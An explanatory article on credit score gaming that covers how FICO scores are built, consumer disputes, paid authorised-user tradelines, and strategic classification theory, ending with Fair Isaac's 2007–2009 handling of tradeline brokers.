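# Credit score gaming and what it shows about the manipulation of deployed models

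## How credit scores work and what there is to manipulate

Credit score gaming is the practice of raising a credit score without becoming a safer borrower. A credit score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt, and lenders in the United States use it to decide whom to lend to and how much to charge. The dominant score comes from FICO (formerly Fair Isaac Corporation), which launched it in 1989. According to FICO's guide to the scores (FICO, 2026), they usually range from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers, and 90% of top US lenders use them. The average score was 714 in April 2026, according to the autumn edition of *FICO Score Credit Insights* (FICO, 2026).

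A few points can decide whether a person gets a loan and what it costs, so people try to raise their scores directly as well as manage their debts. Some pay to be added to a stranger's account so that its history counts toward their own score, and others flood the credit bureaus with disputes or report identity thefts that never happened. The score is also a predictive model that the public has known about and responded to for more than 35 years, so its history is relevant to newer models that people have the same motive to manipulate, such as the AI systems that now screen job applicants and research papers. In their survey *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*, Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024) call consumers' ability to game their own data an under-explored aspect of credit scores.

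### Who does what

Credit scores are based on data from furnishers, the lenders and other firms that report accounts to credit bureaus. Tens of thousands of furnishers send in data every month, and each account they report becomes a tradeline, one entry in a person's credit file. Reporting is mostly voluntary. The law requires furnishers to be accurate in what they report, but they may choose which bureaus to report to and which fields to fill in. Gibbs and colleagues note that payday loans and most unpaid rent and utility bills seldom reach the main files.

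Three private credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on roughly nine in ten US adults. Each matches incoming accounts to people with its own algorithm, so a person can have three slightly different files, or a fragment of a file containing someone else's debt. The bureaus check the data for inconsistencies but otherwise generally trust furnishers to send complete and accurate records.

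Scorers, chiefly FICO and its competitor VantageScore, design the formulas that turn a file into a number. FICO stores no personal data and does not judge whether a file is accurate. Lenders buy the score, often along with the file, and set their own cut-offs, the scores at which a decision changes. In an example from FICO's guide, one lender offers its lowest rate only to people above 730, while another requires 760. Some cut-offs are public. The *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, lists price adjustments that depend partly on credit score.

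This division of labour creates an opportunity for manipulation. The firm that writes the formula never checks the data, and the bureau that holds the data accepts most of it without verification. The lender that loses money when a score is too high may never have dealt with the borrower before.

### From file to score

A FICO score predicts whether a borrower will become more than 90 days delinquent in the next 24 months, according to Equifax, which sells a version of the score. FICO explains in *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* that it develops the score by comparing credit files from two dates 24 months apart. The earlier files supply the inputs, and the later ones show whether each borrower paid.

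According to Gibbs and colleagues, both FICO and VantageScore rest on logit models, a standard statistical tool for estimating the odds of an event. The scorer takes the logarithm of those odds and stretches it onto the familiar scale:

score = A + B × ln(people who repay ÷ people who default)

A and B are constants that the scorer picks, so adding a given number of points multiplies the odds by the same factor anywhere on the scale. FICO's figures for card accounts in the year to April 2026 fit this fairly well. About 12% of accounts whose holders had scored 600–649 went 90 or more days late, compared with about 5% at 650–699 and under 2% at 700–749. That makes roughly 7 good accounts for every bad one in the lowest of these bands, 19 in the middle band and some 50 or more in the highest, so each 50 points multiply the odds by a little under three. The default rate falls more between the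 lower two bands, by about seven percentage points, than between the upper two, by three or four.

A credit score ranks people by risk, but the probability of default at a given score changes over time. FICO has tracked these changes for three decades. The odds of repayment at a given score peaked early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when government stimulus and lenient lenders kept defaults low, and then fell. These shifts make gaming harder to detect. If people inflate their scores, defaults at each score should rise, but a weaker economy has the same effect, and the default rate alone doesn't show which is the cause.

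The exact formulas are trade secrets, but *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a replica that Federal Reserve Board staff built following industry practice. They used about 300,000 credit files and 312 ready-made variables, such as the age of a person's oldest account. They fitted one equation to thin files (two tradelines or fewer), another to files with serious blemishes and another to the rest. In each equation, the points for a variable change only at set breakpoints. If commercial scores share that design, a borrower who just crosses a breakpoint gains as many points as one who goes further without reaching the next, and the same action can earn different numbers of points in different files.

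FICO does publish the approximate weight of each group of inputs:

| Group of inputs | Weight | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | How recent, severe and frequent late payments are; bankruptcies; debts in collection |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Balances, and utilisation (card balances as a share of card limits) |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the oldest account, the newest account and the average account |
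| Credit mix | 10% | Cards, instalment loans, mortgages |
| New credit | 10% | Recently opened accounts and recent applications |

The formula does not use income, savings, occupation or home address. Several of these would help predict default, but the standard credit files do not contain them.

### One borrower, from data to price

Ruth, an invented borrower, wants to buy a used car. Her credit file lists two credit cards with a combined limit of $6,000 and combined statement balances of $4,800, so her utilisation is 80%. She opened the older card six years ago. The file also lists a student loan in good standing, one card payment that arrived 30 days late last spring, and two recent applications for new cards. Her salary is not used to calculate her score, though the car lender will probably ask about it.

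No outsider can compute her score exactly, so suppose that the lender uses VantageScore 4.0 and that it comes out at 652. Experian's *Auto Loan Rates and Financing for 2026* (2026) gives average used-car rates by that score for the second quarter of the year: 13.93% for borrowers between 601 and 660, and 8.81% for those between 661 and 780. On a loan of $25,000 over five years, the higher rate means about $581 a month and the lower one about $517. The gap over the life of the loan is roughly $3,850, and Ruth is nine points short of the better tier. (She would probably save less than that by scraping into it, since the averages cover wide tiers and lenders draw their lines in different places. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, the federal regulator, starts its own prime band at a FICO score of 660 in its *Borrower risk profiles*.)

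### How people learn the formula

Ruth hardly needs to guess how to gain nine points. The published weights point her to late payments and card balances. With each score, FICO also supplies "score factors", which list the areas that affected it most, in order of importance. This personal list is more useful for raising a score than the weights, which describe people in general.

A refusal would also teach her something. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must give specific reasons. In 2022 the CFPB reminded lenders that they still have notice duties when they use complex algorithms, including AI, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) says that such lenders may not rely on the checklist of stock reasons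 in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons miss the real ones. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, and the withdrawal notice did not question what the guidance had said, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, points out. The rule exists to protect applicants from arbitrary or discriminatory refusals, but it also gives every refused applicant, honest or not, a small piece of information about the model.

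Other tools let people experiment before acting. FICO sells subscribers a simulator that estimates how different credit actions would change several versions of their mortgage scores, which in effect lets them query the model. myFICO's *Loan Savings Calculator* converts a change in score into dollars. *How Raising Your FICO® Score May Save You Thousands*, an article on the same consumer site, gives the monthly payment on a new car as $1,052 for a buyer with a score of 620 and $906 for one with a score of 720. The site also has a community section, and members of such forums can pool what they have learned from a refusal or a sudden jump in score.

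Most people still misunderstand how credit scores are calculated. In a survey of 2,078 adults that FICO commissioned in July 2026, 84% called maintaining or improving their score a priority for the coming year, and 72% checked it several times a year or more. Yet 55% wrongly believed that carrying a small card balance helps their score, and 65% were wrong or unsure about whether income affects it. This combination of motivation and poor knowledge creates a good market for both sound and unsound advice.

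### The right to dispute

Consumers can also try to change the file directly by disputing entries. In the 1960s people usually could not see their own credit reports, and some lenders found the reports unreliable. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the first federal law to address these problems, limits most negative items to seven years in the file and requires a bureau to make a reasonable investigation when a consumer disputes an entry. The bureau normally has 30 days, and it must correct or delete any item it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. The companies that supply the data share responsibility for corrections.

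The case for such a right is strong, because consumers neither buy nor sell the data and so have little leverage over the firms that do. NCLC (2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study that found verified errors in the reports of one consumer in five and serious errors in those of one in 20. NCLC also reports that 5 million people complained to the CFPB about the three bureaus in 2025, and it blames much of the anger on the bureaus' automated handling of disputes. NCLC has a side in this argument, and a complaint doesn't prove an error, but the FTC's figures alone justify giving people some way to challenge what is in their reports.

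A credit bureau that receives a dispute does not know whether the consumer is honest. If it demands more proof, it will stop some false disputes but also turn away some people with serious errors in their reports, who may have no documents for a debt that was never theirs.

### Gaming, improvement and lying

Gaming means changing the data a model receives without changing the quality it should predict, which in Ruth's case is her chance of falling 90 days behind within two years. Improvement means changing that chance itself. Lying, which puts a false statement into the data or takes a true one out, is only one way to game. Another is piggybacking, in which a person pays to become an authorised user of a stranger's card so that its history appears in their own file. This can work even when all the records are accurate. Avery and colleagues suggest that it may widen someone's access to credit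 without any gain in "true creditworthiness".

Suppose first that Ruth pays down her cards just before the statement date. Her file normally shows the balance on her statement, whether she will pay it off in full a few weeks later or carry it for a year. If she pays $4,200 the day before the statement closes, then puts her usual spending back on the cards, her file shows $600 and a utilisation of 10%. This is gaming, because she is no safer, though nobody has lied. The case is harder to judge if Ruth always pays in full, because the $4,800 made her look more indebted than she was and the early payment arguably gives the lender a truer picture. A record of her monthly payments would help to distinguish the two cases. But only a small, selected group of card lenders reported that figure from 2014 to at least 2023, and Gibbs and colleagues trace the gaps to furnishers who want to hide information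 about profitable customers from competitors.

Paying a late bill seems to be a real improvement, since Ruth owes less and has stopped falling further behind. Her score recovers slowly and only in part, because a debt that has already gone to a collection agency stays in the file for seven years even after she pays it. As a rough guide to scale, FICO's student loan data show that borrowers with a recent delinquency lost 38 points on average in the year to April 2026, while those who had resolved an earlier one or moved into another repayment status gained 16. The second group is mixed and includes some borrowers who had gone to collections. If Ruth pays the bill with a payday loan, her file improves and the new debt never appears in it, even though her risk may have gone up.

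If Ruth disputes a debt that she knows is hers, she is lying. If the lender fails to confirm the debt in time, the bureau deletes it and her score rises, but her chance of default stays the same. An honest dispute also fits the literal definition of gaming, since removing a stranger's debt from her file doesn't change her habits either. But nobody would call that gaming, because it makes the prediction more accurate. The definition should therefore also require that the change make the score a worse guide to the person. A bureau can apply that test only if it already knows whether the debt is real, and a scorer can't apply it at all, because it works from the file alone.

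## What theory predicts when people respond to a model

A scorer can't tell from a single file whether the borrower has gamed it, but can anticipate how people in general will react to a formula. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once someone tries to use it for control. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives this alongside the catchier version now called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that patterns estimated under one economic policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because people adjust to the policy (the Lucas critique). Credit scores face both problems. The scorer estimates the link between files and defaults from people who were responding to an older formula, but people will respond to the new formula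 once it is in use.

Predicting how much accuracy a score will lose, and who will be harmed, requires a model of how people respond to it. The theory of strategic classification offers several such models.

### The basic game

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set up a game between two players, here a lender and an applicant. The lender moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse) for any set of data. The applicant, whose data are x, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The lender then applies the rule to whatever it receives. The applicant's best response is

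Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from refusal (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2. A refused applicant therefore switches to the lowest-cost acceptable data if the cost is less than 2. Otherwise they change nothing, and neither do applicants the rule already accepts. The lender wants its decision on the altered data to match the right decision on the original data, so every change counts as gaming rather than improvement.

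Hardt and colleagues take their motivating example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts how well a pupil will do, but books are cheap, and parents who knew that the number mattered could buy books without reading them. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a rule close to the best possible when the cost of a change is the price of the new state minus the price of the old one, as it is with books. For arbitrary costs, even an approximate answer is computationally intractable. They also tried the method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little, though the researchers had to assume what gaming would cost the spammers.

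### A loan worth $600

Suppose a loan is worth $600 to each applicant, each extra point of credit score costs $15 to gain by gaming, and lending is profitable only to people whose scores before gaming are 660 or more. If the lender sets its cut-off at 660, applicants will pay to raise their scores by up to $600 ÷ $15 = 40 points to reach it. An applicant at 650 spends $150 and is $450 better off. One at 620 breaks even (assume she games her score anyway), and one at 610 doesn't try because she would have to spend $750. The lender therefore approves everyone who started at 620 or above.

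A lender that anticipates this can raise the cut-off to 700. Only people who started at 660 or higher will then find it worthwhile to raise their scores to the cut-off, so the lender approves the same people as it would have if nobody had gamed. But qualified people at 660 to 699, who used to get the loan without paying to raise their scores, now pay between $15 and $600 each for points that give the lender no information about them. If they are spread evenly over that range, the average is about $308.

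This assumes that everybody can play. Let half of the applicants lack the money or the knowledge, and put 1,000 people evenly across 620–659 and another 1,000 across 660–699:

| Cut-off | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people refused | Spending by qualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 500 | 0 | $0 |
| 680 | 250 | 250 | about $39,000 |
| 700 | 0 | 500 | about $154,000 |

Because of the even spread, the lender makes 500 mistakes wherever it puts the cut-off, but a stricter cut-off means fewer bad loans and more wrongful refusals. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will prefer a cut-off of 700. The qualified applicants it then refuses are those who couldn't or didn't game their scores.

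Real borrowers' likelihood of repaying does not change sharply at 660. Someone at 655 is nearly as likely to repay as someone at 665, so a mistake near the line costs the lender little, but a refused applicant still loses the whole $600. The price of $15 a point is also invented, and much higher prices could still tempt people. Ruth, the car buyer from the previous section, was nine points short of a tier worth up to about $3,850, so by the game's logic she would gain from paying any price below roughly $428 a point.

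### The bill for honest people

What the qualified people at 660–699 have to pay is an example of what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call social burden:

social burden = average, over people who would repay, of the lowest cost of getting accepted

They prove that a lender can't improve on the accuracy of the ordinary cut-off, the one that is best when nobody games, without increasing this burden. People who game make the cheapest change to their data that the lender will accept, so every rule works like a cut-off on the predicted chance of repayment. Raising that cut-off improves accuracy up to some point, because it shuts out unqualified people who game, but each increase also means that people who would have repaid must raise their scores further to qualify. In the $600 example, with everyone able to game, the ordinary cut-off is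 660 and the most accurate is 700.

Milli and colleagues would often choose a cut-off in between. If the cut-off is 680 and everyone games it, the people who pile up there come from 640–679, and half of them are qualified. A lender that earns as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one therefore has no reason to turn them away, so 680 can also be a stable choice. Milli and colleagues also suggest raising a cut-off gradually, since people take time to learn how to game it. Self-published romance authors, for instance, worked out how to game Amazon's recommendations by trading tips in private chat groups.

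The proof assumes that the cost of changing one's data depends only on how much the change raises the predicted chance of repayment, which describes credit files poorly. If piggybacking adds 40 points for less money than paying down a debt does, a scorer can reduce the weight of the cheaper input and may gain accuracy without requiring honest people to raise their scores further. The theorem therefore applies better to lenders that move their cut-offs than to scorers that redesign their formulas.

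Their case study uses 301,536 TransUnion scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, rescaled to 0–100, where 58 is the usual cut-off for prime loans. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. A higher cut-off therefore means that creditworthy black applicants need to gain more points on average than creditworthy white ones, and each increase widens the gap in burden. The gap widens faster if each point is also harder for black applicants to gain, which is plausible because lower wages make debts harder to pay down. The scores are real, but the difficulty of gaining a point is assumed and nobody observed any gaming, so the case study can show who would bear the burden but not how large it is.

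In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis (2022) prove that a rule that approves two groups at equal rates can still leave one group with a greater burden in adapting to it. They also retell a press example about two people with the same income, card debt and credit limit who each receive a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One puts all of it towards the debt, and the other pays off $600 and saves $600. The first ends up with the higher score, though the two are arguably equally likely to repay a loan.

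### Why unequal gaming blurs a score

If every applicant could raise their credit score by exactly 40 points, the lender could subtract 40 and lose no information. When only some can, a score of 700 may belong to a borrower who was always at 700 or to one who raised it from 660 by gaming. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses data that reflect both a person's natural action, meaning how they would behave if nobody were watching, and how easily they can game. As the stakes rise, the data reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural behaviour. The data can also become less informative for existing observers when new ones gain access. Credit scoring is one of the paper's applications, and the argument implies that each new use of a score, by landlords for example, may make it slightly less informative for lenders.

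In their companion paper on manipulable data, the same two economists put this into a formula. A person's observed data are

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ the person's gaming ability, m the general ease of gaming and β the weight that the lender gives to the data. If η and γ are unrelated, the share of the differences in η that the data still reveal is

Var(η) ÷ (Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ))

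When everyone has the same gaming ability, Var(γ) is zero and the data are fully informative, however much people game. Otherwise, giving the data more weight makes them less informative. The table below sets m and both variances to 1. The weights come from Frankel and Kartik, and the other two columns follow from their formulas, with the average squared error scaled to equal 1 when the data are ignored.

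| What the lender does | Weight β | Share revealed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Trusts them as if nobody gamed | 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |

A lender that trusts its data naively does no better than one that ignores them. Re-estimating the model repeatedly recovers most of the loss, and deliberately giving the data less weight than they justify recovers slightly more. Economists have since tested an estimator built on similar logic in a field experiment in Kenya. But this underweighting is hard to sustain, because once the lender has settled on a weight of 0.59, the cleaner data that come in justify a weight of 0.74, which any competitor is free to use.

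*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) shows, in a model with FICO as the leading example, that a scorer can make the commitment on behalf of all lenders. Lenders in the model see only the final score. The best score gives some inputs less weight than is statistically justified, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, so that it stays correct on average. The reduction is larger for inputs that some people can distort much more easily than others, and for inputs that would be especially informative if nobody gamed them. Ball's example of a distortable input is utilisation, which a consumer can lower by spreading spending over several cards. The scheme works only if lenders can't see the inputs, but in practice they often buy the credit file along with the score and can then restore the weight the scorer removed.

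Partly reducing a metric's exposure to gaming can also increase gaming. According to Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, this happens when the evaluation sets a price, such as credit terms, and gaming accounts for most of the variation in the metric. The market's trust in the metric then grows faster than the metric's exposure to gaming shrinks. Gaming never increases this way when a fixed number of places are awarded by rank.

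### When people can also improve

The models so far leave applicants no way to become safer borrowers. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) lets people choose between gaming, improvement and doing nothing. Improvement is harder than gaming but tends to raise the score further, and neither brings a guaranteed number of points. People slightly below the cut-off may gamble on gaming because it is easier, even when improvement would be certain to get them in. People too far below the cut-off to reach it by gaming must improve or give up. A lender that anticipates these choices sets a stricter cut-off, which unqualified people can't reach by gaming, and this pushes them towards improvement. Qualified people with unluckily low scores can still game their way in, and the lender benefits from accepting them.

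Under other assumptions a stricter cut-off has the opposite effect. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, assume that unqualified people copy the profiles of qualified ones, either through fraud, such as identity theft, or by working to become like them. The lender catches a fraud with probability ε, and honest effort succeeds with probability q. If q + ε is at least 1, the share of people who choose fraud rises steadily with the cut-off. When the cut-off is so high that almost nobody gets a loan, neither route is likely to work, so the choice depends only on how much effort or money each takes. If q + ε is below 1, the share rises to a peak and then falls. Theory therefore gives no general answer on whether stricter lending makes people better borrowers, because the effect depends on how likely the lender is to catch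 fraud and how likely honest effort is to succeed.

### Retraining and slow responses

Credit scorers refit their formulas to newer credit files, which people have already adapted to the old formula. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that change the population they describe, and studied what happens when an institution keeps retraining its model on the latest data. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) extends this work to settings where people's data depend on their earlier data as well as on the current model.

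Memory makes retraining less stable, as one of their examples shows. The model is a single number θ, which the institution sets equal to the population value it last observed. The population then moves to 1 + ε × (its current value) + ε × θ, where ε is the strength of the response. With ε at 0.25 and a start at 1, successive models are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they settle at 2. With ε at 0.6 they are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and they never settle. Without the memory term, ε × (its current value), the models settle at 2.5 even when ε is 0.6.

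Brown and colleagues also ran a credit simulation with three copies of the records of 18,357 people from a public data set. One copy reacted to the current model immediately, another reacted one round late, and the third reacted two rounds late. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.1% more when it waited for everyone to catch up. The advantage vanished once the groups had converged. The data are real, but the researchers chose how strongly people respond. Their guarantee that retraining settles down holds only if the response is mild and follows a fixed pattern, and they concede that nobody has a clear way to check this in practice. Even when the model settles, people may go on gaming it at a steady rate.

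*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and borrowers that adapt to each other as strategies with above-average payoffs spread. Moderate lenders accept good borrowers and anyone else who has improved or faked their data, while strict lenders accept only good borrowers who have paid to raise their scores further. A loan is worth 50 units to a borrower, real improvement costs 5 and faking costs 1. The lender earns 10 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. When half of the borrowers are good, every starting point tested led to strict lenders, good borrowers paying for extra points and bad borrowers faking without success. Moderate lending can survive alongside faking only if more than 50 ÷ (50 + 10), or 83%, of borrowers are good.

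Better detection changed this outcome most. Once moderate lenders could recognise fakes, 96% of starting points led to moderate lending with no wasted spending, and bad borrowers actually improved. In another version, strict lenders could spot fakes and told refused applicants how to qualify. Bad borrowers then improved in most runs, though good borrowers kept paying for points they shouldn't have needed. In other runs, lenders relaxed, faking spread, lenders tightened, borrowers improved, and the cycle began again.

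Faster retraining could hurt the lenders. With 85% good borrowers and earnings of 20 on a good loan, 30% of starting points ended with moderate lenders and widespread faking, compared with 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast. Judging by the equations, this seems to happen because a strict lender loses good customers until they learn to meet its demands, and a lender that reacts quickly drops the strict rule before they do. Couto and colleagues note that earlier work with a single decision maker found faster updating less risky, so this result may depend on competition among many lenders.

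### Who knows the rule

The models differ most in what they assume people know.

| Model | What people know | What the lender or scorer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | The exact rule and the cost of every change | The costs, and in the more realistic version only a sample of past outcomes |
| Milli and colleagues | The exact rule, though the burden is there whether or not they respond well | Everyone's chance of repaying and the costs |
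| Frankel and Kartik | The weight on their data and their own gaming ability | How much gaming ability varies, but not any one person's |
| Ball | The scoring formula and how easily they can distort each input | The scorer sees all inputs, the lender only the score |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | The cut-off, their own score and the odds that an action will raise it | The same odds, and how scores relate to repayment |
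| Xie and colleagues | The cut-off and the typical scores of each kind of person, but not their own score | The spread of costs across people |
| Brown and colleagues | The current rule or an older one, depending on the group | The latest data, but not how people will react |
| Couto and colleagues | Only what has paid off for others | Only what has paid off for other lenders |

Credit applicants can look up some cut-offs and the rough weights, but not the formula, and more than half of those in FICO's survey had the effect of a small card balance backwards. Most people therefore can't be expected to work out an exact best response, and models in which they learn late or copy others look more realistic. The models also leave out sellers who learn the rule once and apply it for thousands of customers, which could spread gaming much faster than knowledge of the rule. Hardt and colleagues point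 out that keeping the formula secret offers limited protection, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions.

### Four predictions

The models disagree about a good deal, but they support four predictions that data on credit scores can test.

1. **Cheap inputs.** People will game the inputs that buy the most points per dollar, and those inputs will lose predictive power first, particularly where some people can game them much more easily than others. Scorers should respond by cutting their weight. An input that many people pay to alter, with unequal success, and that still predicts default as well as before would count against this.

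2. **Cut-offs.** Where a decision turns on a known cut-off, too many people will score just above it and too few in the band below. The width of that band should be about the gain from crossing divided by the price of a point, and the people just above should default more often than the scores around them suggest. If applicants can't see or control their exact score, the pile-up will spread out and may be hard to find.

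3. **Disclosure.** Publishing a rule will speed up gaming, starting with people who have money and good information. Secrecy will delay gaming but won't stop it. Telling refused applicants what to change should produce real improvement mainly where lenders can also spot fakes, and elsewhere mostly more gaming.

4. **Costs to honest people.** When lenders answer gaming with higher cut-offs, creditworthy people will pay more or face more refusals, and the heaviest costs will fall on those who have low scores despite being good risks and on those who can't afford to game. Defences that detect gaming directly should cost honest people less. A general tightening that left refusals and spending among good payers unchanged would contradict the prediction.

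## The market in rented credit histories and the scorers' response

In credit scoring, brokers sell places as authorised users on other people's card accounts. Models of strategic classification leave out sellers of this kind. An authorised user may use the card without owing its debts, and lenders usually report the account in that person's credit file as well as the card holder's. Families have long used the arrangement to give a spouse or a student a credit history, and US law helped make it part of credit scoring.

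Regulation B, which requires lenders to explain refusals, has been in force since 1975. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* requires a lender that considers credit history to include any available history of accounts that the applicant and the applicant's spouse may both use, even if only one of them owes the money. *§ 1002.10 Furnishing of credit information* governs how lenders report such accounts to the bureaus. Without these rules, someone who had paid household expenses with a spouse's card for 20 years could apply for a loan with no credit history.

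*Authorized Users on Credit Cards and Credit Reporting*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, explains that the duty to report covers only spouses. But the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.10*, lets a lender report every authorised user the same way, married or not. A husband, a daughter at college and a stranger who has paid a broker can therefore all produce the same entry. Tom Quinn, an executive at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told reporters in 2007 that privacy laws and the Fair Credit Reporting Act left no way to tell family members from strangers, according to Insurance Journal. The score counted them all, and Fair Isaac (2008) said that it had included authorised user accounts automatically since 1989 and that this helped lenders to obey the law.

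### One account in two files

*Authorized User Marketplaces* (Blumenfeld, 2019) explains that an authorised user's file shows when the card holder opened the account, not when the user joined it. Max Blumenfeld co-founded SentiLink, which sells fraud detection to lenders. Someone who joins a 20-year-old account today appears to have had a card for 20 years. Scorers had a good statistical reason to reward such entries, because applicants with large, old authorised user accounts had tended to repay better than applicants without them. But most of those applicants knew the card holder, and the pattern might not hold for people who paid to join.

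Suppose Ruth, the car buyer with a score of 652, pays to be added to a stranger's card. The stranger opened it 20 years ago and owes $500 on a limit of $25,000. Ruth's own two cards are six years old and, say, two years old, with $4,800 owed on limits of $6,000. Once the account appears in her file, the average age of her cards rises from four years to a little over nine. Her utilisation falls from 80% to 17%, since $5,300 is now owed on limits of $31,000. Ruth has not repaid any of her debt, and her late payment is still in the file.

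The same mechanism may lower her score if the stranger misses a payment, as Quinn pointed out in evidence for the FTC.

### Who pays whom

In a typical sale, the buyer pays a broker, the broker pays a card holder with a good record, and the card holder asks the bank to add the buyer to the account. Personal Tradelines, a broker in Denver, had its buyers sign an agreement not to contact the card holder or the bank and not to spend on the card, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Stipulation and Final Agency Order* (2025). The buyer therefore gets only an entry in a credit file.

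The card holder can rent out several places and takes little financial risk, because the buyer never receives a card. VantageScore Facts (2007), a blog, reported that card holders received several hundred dollars and that the broker kept a cut of the buyer's fee. Insurance Journal reported that the payment depended on the quality of the credit line.

Brokers' prices varied widely. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Federal Trade Commission v. RCA Credit Services, LLC et al* (2010) lists packages at $1,300, $2,200 and $3,000 from RCA Credit Services, a Florida company, as well as one customer who paid $600 for a single tradeline and another who paid $950. The FTC said BoostMyScore, another Denver broker, charged between $325 and $4,000. RISMedia reported that complaints to the Better Business Bureau about Top Tradelines mention prices of $1,100 to $4,000.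 At these prices, a payment of several hundred dollars to the card holder would often leave the broker with a large share of the fee, though the figures come from different firms.

Some brokers bought tradelines from wholesalers. RCA, for example, collected its customers' money first and then paid suppliers for the accounts. Its founder, Rick Crosby, testified that he had paid one supplier several thousand dollars for tradelines that, judging by customers' complaints, "never showed up". Another supplier stopped working with him because the tradelines did not seem to be producing results.

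The main risk to card holders was that the bank would shut down their accounts. The FTC quotes advice that BoostMyScore allegedly gave to card holders who had to add a user by phone. If the bank employee became too curious, the card holder should claim to be in a hurry and hang up at once, because this usually closed the account on the employee's screen before anyone could transfer the call to the department that shuts down such accounts.

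Commercial piggybacking seems to have started long after it became possible. FICO scores had counted authorised users since 1989, but Crosby testified that RCA began selling tradelines only in 2006. According to a June 2007 NPR story carried by WUSF (2007), brokers had appeared in the past year or so. Parents and spouses had known for years that a shared card could build a credit history. The new businesses, run largely through websites, could match a person with a poor score to a stranger with a good one.

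### Fair Isaac changes its mind

In June 2007 the Associated Press was preparing a story on a broker called Instant Credit Builders. After it contacted Fair Isaac, the company said it would change its score to close the loophole, according to the Los Angeles Times' copy of the story, *Doling out cash for better credit*. Lenders had also raised concerns. The next version, FICO 08, would ignore all authorised user accounts and was due to reach lenders from September. Fair Isaac accused the new credit repair services of selling card histories to misrepresent applicants' records.

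Fair Isaac also said its research showed that the new formula would predict better without the accounts. The comparison was between two whole formulas, so it does not show that authorised user accounts had stopped predicting repayment. A new version can improve for many reasons, and genuine family members' accounts may still have helped predict repayment.

People in the industry disagreed about whether the brokers' customers were doing anything illegal. In the NPR story, Craig Focardi, a credit scoring expert at the research firm TowerGroup, called the practice a loophole, not fraud. Ginny Ferguson of the National Association of Mortgage Brokers called it outright fraud. Her members had a direct interest because they signed contracts with the lenders who would bear the losses. Citibank said only that it did not condone the practice, according to LAist's copy of the story.

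The planned fix would have affected far more family members than brokers' customers. Fair Isaac estimated that more than 50 million people were legitimate authorised users. *Fair Isaac To Keep Authorized Card Account Users In FICO 08*, in *American Banker*, reported the company's figure that 35% of credit files had at least one such user. An October 2007 law journal post, *A Change in the FICO Scoring System Seals the Gap*, cites a study by the website Credit.com in which 61% of self-identified authorised users were women. It also quotes the site's president, John Ulzheimer, who expected that users with no other credit history would lose their scores and probably face rejection. He advised them to become joint account holders, which would preserve the history but make them liable for the debt.

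Several banks told Fair Isaac that they relied on the FICO score to meet their legal duty to consider a spouse's credit, Quinn explained in American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. If the new version left out authorised users, Quinn said, "they wouldn't use it because they would have to work around it." A bank would have needed another way to consider the shared accounts, perhaps by having staff read the file.

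On 31 July 2008 Fair Isaac announced that it would restore the accounts to FICO 08, with a patent-pending method to limit the effect of tampering. TransUnion became the first bureau to sell the new score on 29 January 2009, according to its announcement, *Fair Isaac Introduces Newest, Most Predictive FICO Score to Market* (2009). That was between two and three years after RCA's first sales and about 19 months after Fair Isaac promised a fix. The new method protected only lenders that bought FICO 08, and many kept using older versions for years.

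VantageScore, which the three bureaus owned, had never counted authorised user accounts. Its chief executive, Barrett Burns, told *American Banker* that the score was meant to assess the applicant's risk, not the account holder's. He denied that using such a score would make lenders less compliant with the law. Regulation B names accounts that both spouses may use, which supports the banks, but its official commentary lets a lender restrict the types of credit history it considers if it applies the restriction to everyone regardless of sex or marital status. The duty falls on the lender rather than the scorer, so a lender could buy a score without these accounts and consider them separately, though the banks that complained did not want the extra work.

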